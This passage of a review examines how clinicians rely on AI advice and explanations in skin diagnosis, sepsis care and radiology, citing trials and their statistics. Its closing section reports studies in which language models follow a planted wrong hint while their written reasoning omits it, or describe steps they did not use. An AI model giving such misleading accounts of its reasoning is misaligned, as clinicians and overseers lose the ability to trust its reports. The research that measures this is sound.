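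The physicians also often didn't make use of the AI's good advice. The AI was right 79% of the time, but the first diagnosis of physicians using it was right only about 33% of the time. Even if all their correct answers came on cases the AI got right, they put the correct diagnosis first in only about 42% of those cases. They included it among their three answers much more often, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's suggestion below their own. Doctors who nearly always prefer their own ideas will resist the AI's mistakes, but they aren't relying on it appropriately.

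Xu and colleagues also measured deference directly. They called a participant deferential if she got every case wrong on which the AI was wrong. That definition doesn't fit the physicians well, because a physician who ignored the AI completely would usually still meet it. If she were right 11.5% of the time, she would get both of two such cases wrong 78% of the time, and all of three wrong 69% of the time.

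This weakens two findings that the news reports repeat. One is that the people who deferred most were the least accurate without AI. The other is that 320 medical students, who did the physicians' task, deferred more than the physicians. Both may be true, but less accurate participants would more often be counted as deferring even if they never looked at the AI's answer.

The written explanation did have one apparent benefit for physicians. Those who saw it were more confident when they were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. The correlation persisted when the AI was wrong. A primary care physician who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist, which may be more useful than a few extra correct diagnoses from photographs.

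### Whether the two results conflict

Explanations appeared to help dermatologists by 2.8 points and hurt primary care physicians by 8.1 points. But the confidence interval for the primary care estimate includes a gain of 4.4 points, so both studies are compatible with a small benefit like the dermatologists', and the effect may not differ between the two groups.

| Possible cause | Chanda and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
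|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Dermatologists only, with varying experience | Physicians and students on one task, laypeople on an easier one |
| Vocabulary | Always dermatologists' features | Always standard clinical signs |
| Marks on the image or prose | Always both together | Randomly assigned, but never both together |
| Timing | AI always on screen from the start | Randomly assigned |
| How often the AI was wrong | Not varied | Not varied |

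The news reports emphasise expertise as the cause, which is plausible because a dermatologist can weigh a lopsided mole against everything else she sees. But laypeople and physicians did different tasks, so comparing them can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of task difficulty. Physicians and students did the same task, but the problem with the deference measure makes their results hard to interpret. Among dermatologists, those with more years of experience didn't benefit more.

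Using dermatologists' vocabulary probably isn't enough to make an explanation informative. GPT-4V, which generated the explanations for laypeople, was prompted to follow a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma, covering features such as asymmetry, border and colour. The explanations read like a dermatologist's reasoning but still misled people. The German system also uses dermatologists' terms, but it learned to detect the features from annotated images, whereas GPT-4V was given a diagnosis and looked for features that would fit it. This difference could matter a great deal when the diagnosis is wrong, though neither study tested it.

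A mark on the image may help because it gives the reader a particular place to check. This is also conjecture, since the German display always combined the mark with text and none of the displays for physicians did. An experiment could test it by showing dermatologists and primary care physicians the same named features with and without marks, for both right and wrong diagnoses. The form of the text may also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several forms in radiology, including step-by-step rationales.

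The AI's error rate would matter more in practice than either study can show. The researchers selected images so that the physicians' AI would be right 79% of the time. On ordinary test images, its balanced accuracy for the four main conditions was 47.8%. Going by the table's figures for laypeople, if the AI were right half the time and people responded to it in the same way, those with written explanations would be about four points less accurate than with no AI. People might learn to distrust such a tool, but only if they found out about its errors.

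### Committing to a judgement first

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, to prevent anchoring, in which people's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see. Kempt and Nagel had proposed software that works this way, and the clinicians in Norway followed the same order. Zewe adds that the AI could then draw attention to other possible conditions, instead of supplying the clinician's first idea.

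The study tested this by randomly assigning half the participants to answer before seeing the AI, after which they could revise their answer. The other half saw the AI from the start, answered, and then reconsidered with the AI hidden. Final accuracy was the same in both orders, for both laypeople and physicians. The results are therefore much weaker support for letting the human go first than the "clear evidence" Xu and colleagues describe.

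More participants did count as deferential when the AI came first. Among laypeople the increase averaged 8.4 points. Among physicians it was largest with written explanations, at 19 points, and this is probably the result that the lead author had in mind when he told Columbia DBMI that the order produced "particularly strong deference" in physicians. None of these differences was statistically significant. Random assignment makes the deference measure fairer here, since both groups should be equally skilled, but there were only about 19 physicians for each combination of display and order. A difference of 19 points comes to three or four people. (They also took part online, and the statistical tables include physicians aged "under 18", so some of the background information must be wrong.)

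The experiment could also have understated the effect. Participants who saw the AI first got a second chance to think without it, which they wouldn't get in a busy clinic. The physicians who appeared to resist wrong advice had answered before seeing the AI, so physicians might not resist it as well if the diagnosis were already on the screen.

There are good reasons to ask clinicians for a first judgement even if the evidence about anchoring is thin. Critical engagement depends on having one. Recording it would also let a hospital measure how often its staff abandon right answers or keep wrong ones, at least for patients whose diagnosis later becomes certain. The software could also adapt its explanation to the clinician's answer. Xu and colleagues suggest a short rationale for routine cases, with similar cases or conflicting features when the clinician's diagnosis differs from the AI's.

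The main drawback of requiring a first diagnosis before showing the AI's result is the time it takes. This experiment couldn't measure that, because the researchers had everyone answer twice to keep the effort equal. As a rough estimate, if entering a first diagnosis took 15 seconds, a radiologist who reads images for 100 patients a day, like those Lebovitz and colleagues observed, would spend 25 minutes a day doing so. Those radiologists already formed an opinion before looking at the AI's result, so the extra work for them would mostly be typing. A doctor who currently glances at the AI's result first would also have to form an opinion without it. That is the purpose of the rule, but it also makes the rule harder to enforce.

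The rule works best when a clinician already has a specific question to answer, such as whether a mole is a melanoma. A sepsis alert often concerns a patient whom nobody suspected of having sepsis, so there is no first judgement to record. Getting one in advance would require clinicians to assess every patient on the ward, and to do so again whenever the score changed. For such alerts, designers have to protect the clinician's judgement another way, such as by changing what the alert recommends.

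## Sepsis: whether less prescriptive advice protects the clinician's judgement

When a system names one treatment, the doctor can simply accept or reject it. If it listed several reasonable treatments, or only warned against bad ones, she would have to choose for herself and might think harder about the patient. Researchers have tested this idea on one of the hardest decisions in sepsis, how to maintain a patient's blood pressure.

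### How much fluid, how much vasopressor

In severe sepsis, blood pressure can fall so low that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors raise it mainly with intravenous fluid, which increases blood volume, or with vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that tighten the blood vessels. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can reduce the blood supply to the hands, feet and gut.

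Guidelines recommend starting with about 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight and adding a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. They also tell doctors to adapt this to the patient. Doctors still have a lot to decide when a patient has heart failure, has already received several litres of fluid and still has low blood pressure. Good doctors disagree about such patients, and the outcome rarely shows who was right, because survival in intensive care follows dozens of these decisions and nobody can see what would have happened with a different dose.

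Advice about treatment needs a different kind of explanation from a diagnosis. A doctor needs grounds for believing a diagnosis, but to accept a treatment she also needs to know why it is better than the alternatives. Suppose a system recommends a vasopressor and lists high lactate and low blood pressure as the reasons. Those are good reasons to believe the patient is very ill, but they support giving fluid just as well.

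### Negotiating with the AI Clinician

The best-known system for this decision is the AI Clinician, which learned from the records of thousands of intensive care patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results. For each group, it recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for the next four hours, choosing the one that seems most likely to lead to survival in the end.

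Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients from hospital records. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done. Participants saw one patient without AI, one with only a recommendation, one with a recommendation and a SHAP chart, and one with a chart that ranked five treatments by the model's score.

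Participants found the recommendation more useful with the SHAP chart than without it, and said it gave them more confidence. But the chart hardly changed their decisions. They chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice.

The chart explained why the model had put the patient in a particular state, but not why patients in that state should get one treatment rather than another. An explanation meant to support action would have had to include the reason for the treatment. One clinician couldn't see why a low level of urea in the blood "would lead to starting fluids and not vasopressors", and went against the advice.

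Half of the participants took some parts of the advice and left others, which the researchers hadn't expected. One decided to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added a little. Another agreed with the vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Sivaraman and colleagues call this negotiation. Of the other twelve, seven ignored the advice, three accepted or rejected it whole, and two always accepted at least part of it.

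Negotiation looks a lot like critical engagement, and Sivaraman and colleagues consider it the closest of these patterns to appropriate reliance. But they had no standard for a good decision, so they couldn't tell whether the negotiated treatments were better than the model's or the clinicians' own. Many participants didn't think a better explanation would settle a disagreement. Eleven wanted more information from the bedside. One said that if the AI's advice about fluid differed from the clinician's, the clinician should walk into the room, raise the patient's legs (which briefly sends more blood to the heart, as a dose of fluid would) and do an ultrasound scan.

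*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how the AI Clinician's advice affected the doses doctors prescribed. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for patients from existing records. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation.

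| Added information | Average change in fluid dose, up or down (ml per hour) |
|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) |
| AI recommendation | 90 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 |

The recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no further effect. The results for vasopressors were similar. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely than those who rated them as useless, which is another reason to be wary of ratings.

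These explanations also described the patient rather than the choice of treatment. They listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the state the model had assigned him to. Several doctors said these measurements made no physiological sense as reasons.

The study measured how far doses moved, not whether they moved in the right direction, so it can't show that the explanations were useless. Nagendran and colleagues couldn't judge which direction was right because, as they point out, there is no gold standard for treating sepsis.

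### A model that is weakest where doctors need it

Another team led by Sivaraman avoided this problem by asking experts to rate every possible treatment. Their October 2026 preprint, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), used a newer model that finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and groups them by the treatment they received. There are 12 treatments, each combining a choice about fluid with a choice about vasopressors. The model recommends the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate among those similar patients.

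This method could go wrong in the same way as the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. Doctors reduce vasopressors when a patient is getting better. These patients are less likely to die anyway, so reducing the drugs can look like a good treatment. The model compares patients who are about equally ill, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

The researchers first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients it hadn't learned from. They estimated how patients would have fared under its advice by giving more weight to those whose doctors had treated them as the model would have. The table shows the estimated difference between the model's treatments and the doctors' on a scale that mostly reflects survival, with positive numbers favouring the model.

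| Patients | Model compared with doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.97 | +1.22 to +4.61 |
| Abnormal results in many body systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to +1.38 |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 | −4.97 to +3.72 |
| Very different plausible treatments | −1.43 | −4.21 to +1.83 |
| Severe organ failure | +2.37 | −1.28 to +5.37 |

The model did better than the doctors overall but lost its advantage in three of the four groups of complex patients. The estimates for those three groups were negative, but all the intervals include zero, so they don't show that the model was worse than the doctors. Relative to the doctors, though, it did significantly worse for patients with many abnormal results, and for those whose plausible treatments were very different, than it did for everyone else. Severe organ failure made no such difference, so the model's weakness seems to be hard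 treatment choices rather than severe illness.

That is awkward, because doctors don't need much help with easy choices. In interviews for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, clinicians doubted that AI could change decisions that guidelines and hospital policy already dictate. They were more interested in a system that would interrupt faulty reasoning. One wanted something to "short-circuit" doctors' mental shortcuts and prompt them to pause.

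### One treatment, several options or a warning

The researchers then tested whether doctors could still benefit from this imperfect advice in complex cases. They recruited 228 American critical care physicians, most at academic hospitals, and wrote six vignettes based on real patients. One describes a previously healthy 63-year-old woman with sepsis from a kidney infection. Her blood pressure is 71/53 after a litre of fluid. She has had much less fluid than guidelines recommend, which is a reason to give more, but she is slightly breathless and her lungs crackle faintly, which could mean they are already filling with fluid. Her blood tests aren't back yet.

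For each patient, the physician chose a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to one of three kinds of advice: the single treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death, two or three low-risk options to consider, or one to three high-risk options to avoid. They expected the less prescriptive formats to leave physicians more room for their own assessment. Each physician chose plans for four to six patients, one of them without advice.

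Five sepsis experts, who didn't see the AI's advice, had rated every option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). Each patient's highest-rated options counted as the best treatments. This standard is based on opinion and is sometimes weak. The experts had to discuss 28 of the 88 options because their ratings were so far apart, and for some patients even the best treatment scored only 5.

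| What physicians saw | Chose a best treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format was significantly better or worse than having no AI. The only significant difference between formats was that physicians did better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. The single recommendation may also be better than no AI, since its 9-point advantage was fairly close to significant, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

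Even the difference between formats is less certain than it looks. The researchers had planned to compare the experts' ratings of the chosen treatments on the full scale from 1 to 7, but they switched to the share of best treatments because it is easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, which they also report, the single recommendation did better than the options to avoid, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

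The comparison between 56.3% and 31.8% is more surprising. The single recommendation was a best treatment only about a third of the time, so physicians who always followed it would have done much worse than physicians with no AI. Yet physicians who received it did at least as well as those with no AI, and their decisions show that they didn't do so by ignoring the advice.

### Landing next to the advice

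Physicians often chose a treatment close to the recommended one. The researchers measured closeness on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. A plan is adjacent to the recommended one if it is the same on one side and one step away on the other. Here is a simplified grid for an invented patient, for whom the model recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor:

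| | Remove fluid with a diuretic | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No vasopressor** | other | adjacent | recommended | adjacent |
| **One vasopressor** | other | other | adjacent | other |
| **Several vasopressors** | other | other | other | other |

The real grids also included conditional plans, such as giving fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the fluid doesn't work. The model couldn't recommend these because its training hadn't included them. But when physicians saw its recommendation for the woman with the kidney infection, the share who chose a conditional plan next to the recommended one on the grid rose by 24 percentage points. Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation, meaning that a clinician moves towards the advice without fully accepting it.

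The next table compares physicians who saw a single recommendation with physicians who had no AI. It separates patients for whom following the advice would have worked well from those for whom it would have worked badly.

| Share of decisions | No AI | One recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended plan, all patients | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| Adjacent plan, all patients | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| Adjacent plan, good advice | 48.7% | 21.3% |
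| Adjacent plan, poor advice | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Across all patients, the recommendation made no difference to how often physicians chose adjacent plans, but its effect depended on whether the advice was good. Physicians given good advice chose adjacent plans much less often than they would have without it, while those given poor advice seem to have chosen them more often. That increase wasn't significant on its own, but the difference between the effects of good and poor advice was.

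When the advice was poor, moving to an adjacent plan usually led to a better treatment. In these cases, an adjacent plan was far more likely than a more distant one to be a best treatment, which helps explain how physicians could see a mostly wrong recommendation and still choose well.

It also shows a limit of judging reliance by whether clinicians accept or reject advice. On a grid of 14 treatments, wrong advice can be nearly right, which isn't possible when there are only two answers, as in the earlier sepsis example about when disagreement helps. A physician who doubles the recommended fluid has rejected the advice by a strict count, but she may have used it well.

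However, physicians with AI advice chose the recommended plan itself more than three times as often as physicians without AI did, and this increase wasn't significantly larger when the advice was good. Some of them therefore accepted bad advice. They were selective about which recommendations to adjust, but there is no clear evidence that they were selective about which to accept.

The success of adaptation may also depend on the choice of patients. There were only six, and when the advice was poor, the best treatment was often next to the recommended one. If the model had been further off, a physician who moved most of the way towards its advice would have ended up with a bad plan.

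The researchers also did not observe physicians adapting. They compared decisions made with advice to decisions made without it, instead of asking each physician for a plan before and after seeing the advice. The results fit equally well whether physicians started with their own plans and moved towards the model's, or started with the model's plan and corrected it. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

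### Whether a list of options leaves the choice open

In this experiment, less prescriptive advice still steered physicians, although the argument for it is that a physician who has to choose will reason for herself. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider picked one of them 38.5% of the time, while physicians without AI picked those same treatments 15.6% of the time. When the listed options were poor, physicians who saw them picked one 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% without AI. Warnings against a good treatment also reduced the share of physicians who chose it, from 15.5% to 4.1%.

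A physician given several options still needs reasons to choose between them. If two very different treatments have similar estimated risks, she has to work out which one suits her patient and also why the model rates both well. One participant found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Of the physicians told which options to avoid, 23 wrote that they would have preferred to know what to do.

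A single recommendation may have helped because it gave physicians something definite to test. Physicians who saw one were more likely than the others to say that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. Seven participants wrote that it had made them think harder or look at the patient again, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One felt as though "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

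That is weak evidence, given that 158 physicians left comments. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were also more likely to say that it had given them their initial plan. This display apparently encouraged physicians to second-guess their own plans, which is close to what Lim and colleagues mean by critical engagement, but also to start from the machine's plan, which is what Kempt and Nagel feared.

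So the experiment casts doubt on whether withholding a recommendation is enough to preserve independent reasoning. It doesn't show that recommendations help reasoning, since even the best format didn't clearly improve on having no AI. It also didn't test evaluative AI, because the lists gave physicians options and risk estimates without clinical arguments for or against each option.

We can learn little about explanations from these results, because the researchers varied the form of the advice but not what they told physicians about its basis. The single recommendation came with a note that it was based on what had happened to 100 similar patients. In their comments, 23 physicians asked for a causal explanation of the advice and 10 wanted to know which clinical features the AI had used.

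Researchers could test this by giving every physician a single recommendation and adding, for half of them, the model's reason for preferring it to the nearest alternative. For the woman with the kidney infection, the reason would explain why she should have more fluid now instead of a vasopressor. If physicians wrote down a plan first, the researchers could see who changed it, in which direction, and whether the reason had helped them change it by the right amount. The present model couldn't supply such a reason, because its recommendation is based only on there being fewer deaths among patients who received one treatment.

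### Alerts that staff act on

Hospitals mostly use AI at an earlier stage, to spot sepsis before staff have recognised it. Early treatment is also more standardised. Once a doctor suspects sepsis, the usual protocol is to give antibiotics, measure lactate and take blood cultures within three hours. So she may need fewer reasons to act than when choosing between fluid and a vasopressor on the second day.

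Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch for its emergency department. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, report that the hospital's clinical leaders gave interpretability a low priority. Sepsis has many causes but its treatment is much the same, so the leaders were willing to give up some interpretability for better predictions.

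Sepsis Watch went into use in November 2018. It shows each patient as a coloured card. Black means the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, and red, orange and yellow mean high, medium and low risk. The card gives no reasons for its colour. A specially trained nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches the cards. When one turns black or red, the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency physician. Treatment starts only if the physician agrees, and the nurse then checks that the team completes it.

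In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), seven of the physicians and eight of the nurses described how nurses called physicians about possible sepsis. Physicians said they were more likely to ignore automatic pop-up alerts, whereas a call from a colleague got their attention at once. Nurses learned to open with a detail from the chart to show that they knew the case. A nurse might mention that the patient had come in with a cough and had already received antibiotics, then ask whether the physician was thinking of sepsis.

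The nurses were therefore giving physicians reasons from the chart, not from the model. In Muralidharan and Savulescu's terms, this is justification without explanation. When physicians asked why the system had rated a patient as high-risk, the nurses couldn't tell them. Physicians found this hardest to accept when the patient looked well, which is when an early warning is most valuable.

Clinicians sometimes worked out their own explanations. One physician was convinced that ordering blood cultures triggered a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, and may have been right. The model's inputs include things doctors do when they already suspect an infection, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, because including them improved its predictions. An alert based mainly on a physician's own suspicion shouldn't make her much more suspicious. She could recognize such an alert from a faithful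 list of reasons, but a red card with no reasons looks like independent evidence.

Physicians responded to the outputs even without being given reasons. Even those who distrusted an output said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner, much as the Norwegian clinicians did with infant 8. They complained more often about interruptions than about missing reasons, especially when the call told them nothing new.

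In their 2023 paper, Sivaraman and colleagues mention Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), another sepsis alert that clinicians came to accept after initial ambivalence. They suggest that such systems may have succeeded because developers could check them against known diagnoses, because the systems helped staff coordinate care and set priorities without replacing clinical judgement, and because sceptical clinicians could easily ignore them. None of these reasons depends on explaining individual alerts. The last reason doesn't fit Sepsis Watch well, though, because the phone call was meant to make the alert hard to ignore.

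Clinicians may accept a system that doesn't benefit patients, and the early papers on Sepsis Watch were not meant to show that patients benefited. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* says that Sepsis Watch improved compliance with the treatment protocol. But its figures, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, come from the months before the launch. Sendak and colleagues had published them as a baseline for a later comparison.

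They planned to compare patients before and after the launch. If care improved, the improvement could be attributed only to the whole programme: the model, the nurse's reading of the chart, the phone call, the checking afterwards, and the extra attention to sepsis that came with months of training. (Some physicians said that just expecting a call made them more vigilant.) The alerts came without explanations, so the comparison couldn't measure the effect of explaining them. Success would show that a hospital can do well without explanations, but they might still have helped.

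COMPOSER, the San Diego system described at the beginning, shows nurses the main reasons for its alerts, and Boussina and colleagues found that fewer patients died when it was in use. They suggest that it helped to send alerts to nurses, who open patients' charts often and can decide whether to involve a doctor. They don't attribute the fall in deaths to the reasons on the screen. When a nurse passed an alert on, the patient was more likely to get antibiotics in time. The nurse's message may have sped up treatment, but nurses presumably pass on alerts about patients who look septic, and doctors would probably have treated those patients quickly anyway.

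Sendak and colleagues propose a larger trial that would randomly assign whole hospitals or departments to use Sepsis Watch. This would give a much better estimate of the programme's effect on patients. It would show the effect of explanations only if some of the hospitals also added the model's reasons to the coloured card while keeping the same nurses, training and phone calls.

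## Radiology: whether a language model's stated reasoning helps

A language model can write an argument for its diagnosis, whereas a coloured card gives no reasons for an alert and a feature attribution only lists inputs. Shown a chest scan, the model might describe a blocked vessel in the right lung, note that the patient had a knee replacement two weeks ago, and conclude that she has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. This reads like a colleague's reasoning and, unlike an attribution, includes the medical connection between the findings and the diagnosis.

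A chain-of-thought explanation is less closely connected to the model's own workings than a SHAP explanation is. SHAP calculates its shares from how the prediction changes, whereas a chain-of-thought explanation involves no measurement. The model writes it the same way it writes the answer, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and the steps it writes need not be the ones that led to the answer. They may well have influenced the answer, though, because the model predicts each piece of text from everything before it, including any reasoning it has already written.

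Written explanations made wrong skin diagnoses more persuasive to laypeople. Radiologists should be much better at spotting a bad argument about a scan, so stated reasoning has a better chance of helping in an experiment with radiologists.

### 101 radiologists and 20 cases

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a series of picture puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words.

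The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group had no support. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a chain-of-thought explanation that led step by step to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no support (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
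|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 | −1.8 to +11.8 |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | +2.5 | −4.0 to +9.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 80% | +12.2 | +5.3 to +19.2 |

Comparing the chain-of-thought group with the short-answer group isolates the effect of the explanation. The chain-of-thought group scored 7.2 points higher, or about one and a half more correct diagnoses out of 20. The short answers also sometimes included a brief rationale, though it mostly repeated the case. They averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the chain-of-thought explanations.

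The 7.2-point gain only just reached statistical significance. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the gain was 7.0 points and no longer significant. The groups had only 23 to 30 members, so a few unusually good radiologists could have accounted for much of the gain. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

### Whether the radiologists caught the errors

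Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning did not follow its wrong diagnoses less often. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they gave GPT-4's diagnosis 30.4% of the time with chain-of-thought and 30.6% of the time with the short answer. This conflicts with Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in a model's output.

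The evidence for the claim is stronger in the comparison with the list of five. When a diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed the diagnosis 80.0% of the time. But a list is a different kind of advice, and the chain-of-thought group's lead over the list group was also no longer statistically significant after adjusting for radiologists' characteristics.

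The published percentages and group sizes are enough to work out how many cases each figure represents, and so to estimate roughly where the 7.2 points came from.

| | Short answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 was right | 15 of 20 cases | 16 of 20 cases |
| Radiologists followed it when it was right | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Radiologists followed it when it was wrong | 28.3% | 30.4% |
| Correct diagnoses that matched GPT-4's, as a share of all cases | 66.7% | 73.9% |

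The 7.2-point difference in the last row equals the whole gain. Correct diagnoses that disagreed with GPT-4 must therefore have contributed about equally in the two groups, although the chain-of-thought group had one fewer wrong output to correct.

About 4.4 of the 7.2 points come from the one extra case that GPT-4 got right. Asking a language model to reason step by step can make its answers more accurate, but a hospital could get that benefit without showing anyone the reasoning. The other 2.8 points come from radiologists following right answers more often, which is a real benefit because it reduces under-reliance. However, they also followed wrong answers a little more often, so the display may just have made all advice slightly more persuasive.

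The chain-of-thought group also often rejected a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one. It rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, but it must have replaced fewer than a third of them with the correct diagnosis, because its overall score was below GPT-4's 80%.

The quality of the explanation seems to have made little difference. With chain-of-thought, radiologists followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the explanation was also correct and 94.0% of the time when it wasn't. They may have recognised the right diagnosis despite a flawed explanation, as an expert should, or they may have paid little attention to the explanation.

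The researchers tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's varying accuracy in two ways. In one analysis, they kept only cases in which its diagnosis and explanation were both right, or both wrong, in every format. Radiologists without support scored 77.6%, those with the short answer 89.6%, those with chain-of-thought 94.0% and those with the list 95.8%. These percentages are consistent with a set of just eight cases. Chain-of-thought had no significant effect. The researchers rightly object that this analysis leaves out the cases on which support made the most difference. With so few cases, and most people doing well on them, it could also easily have missed a modest benefit.

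The other analysis kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right. With chain-of-thought, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high as with the short answer, a significant difference. This is the best evidence in the study that the reasoning helped, and not just the extra right answer. But the figure averages over right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show that radiologists became better at catching errors. The accounting above suggests that it mostly reflects radiologists accepting right advice more readily.

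### What changes with a better model

The experiment used a February 2024 version of GPT-4, which was already old when the radiologists took part in late 2025. *Large language models in radiology exams* (Atlanoğlu and Gedik, 2026) tested newer models on 100 multiple-choice radiology questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90% correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 86%. Those scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's 80%, since choosing from a list is easier than naming a disease. Nobody in that study used the models' explanations to make a decision.

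Pooled trials don't show whether a model's stated reasoning helps. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies published up to June 2025 that compared clinicians working with a language model to clinicians working alone, but could combine only two to estimate accuracy. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model's explanation from the rest of its help.

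Better models also make the question harder to study, because they give wrong advice less often unless researchers plant it. Their remaining errors might be harder to spot if their stated reasoning is more persuasive.

### Whether the stated steps drive the answer

Spitzer and colleagues describe radiologists as using GPT-4's stated reasoning to judge whether its answer is right. The radiologists could be judging the medical argument on its merits, or they could be judging how GPT-4 reached its answer, which requires the stated reasoning to reflect that process accurately.

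Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a chain-of-thought explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that were causally important to the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, though it may leave out minor calculations. If the model gives the same answer when a step is replaced with its opposite, that step was irrelevant. An explanation can also fail by leaving out an important factor.

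They give two reasons to expect such failures. A language model carries out many calculations in parallel, while its explanation is a single sequence of steps. It also often has several routes to the same answer, so the one it describes may not have been necessary. Researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on something like a memorised table of sums for numbers of about that size. But when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

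Tests on medical questions find similar gaps. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model had to quote the part of the question it was using for each step of its reasoning. The researchers then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

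*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) treats this experiment as the closest thing so far to a way to measure faithfulness in clinical reasoning. But the 10% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A good doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray would usually make the same diagnosis without the cough, even though the cough was one of her reasons.

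Another test by Afolabi and colleagues is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They added a hint to each question that named a wrong option as correct. The models scored between 86% and 92% without the hint, but chose the wrong option 74% to 85% of the time when it was included. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of its answers.

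Radiologists have reason to worry about this, because requests for scans often name the disease the referring doctor suspects. That hint is subtler than the one in the experiment and may influence a model less. If the model does follow it, its explanation could present the referring doctor's guess as a conclusion from the image.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in exam questions, such as the patient's age or "acute" to "chronic". Eleven small open models neither mentioned the new detail nor changed their answer in 72.9% of cases. One model, asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, kept reasoning about the acute form. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after nearly all the edits they reviewed, so keeping it was usually reasonable. Leaving out an unimportant detail doesn't make an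 explanation unfaithful, so the 72.9% probably overstates the problem. But the researchers also found that corrupting the models' written reasoning left accuracy unchanged, and that the models did just as well when they answered without writing any.

By contrast, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) found in *Position, Not Provenance* that the written reasoning of two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, usually affected their answers to questions about radiology images. They changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, for instance from "present" to "absent", and let the model continue to an answer. LLaVA-Med gave the answer that the edited reasoning implied in 73.5% of the cases where the edit should have mattered, and MedGemma did so in 61.6%.

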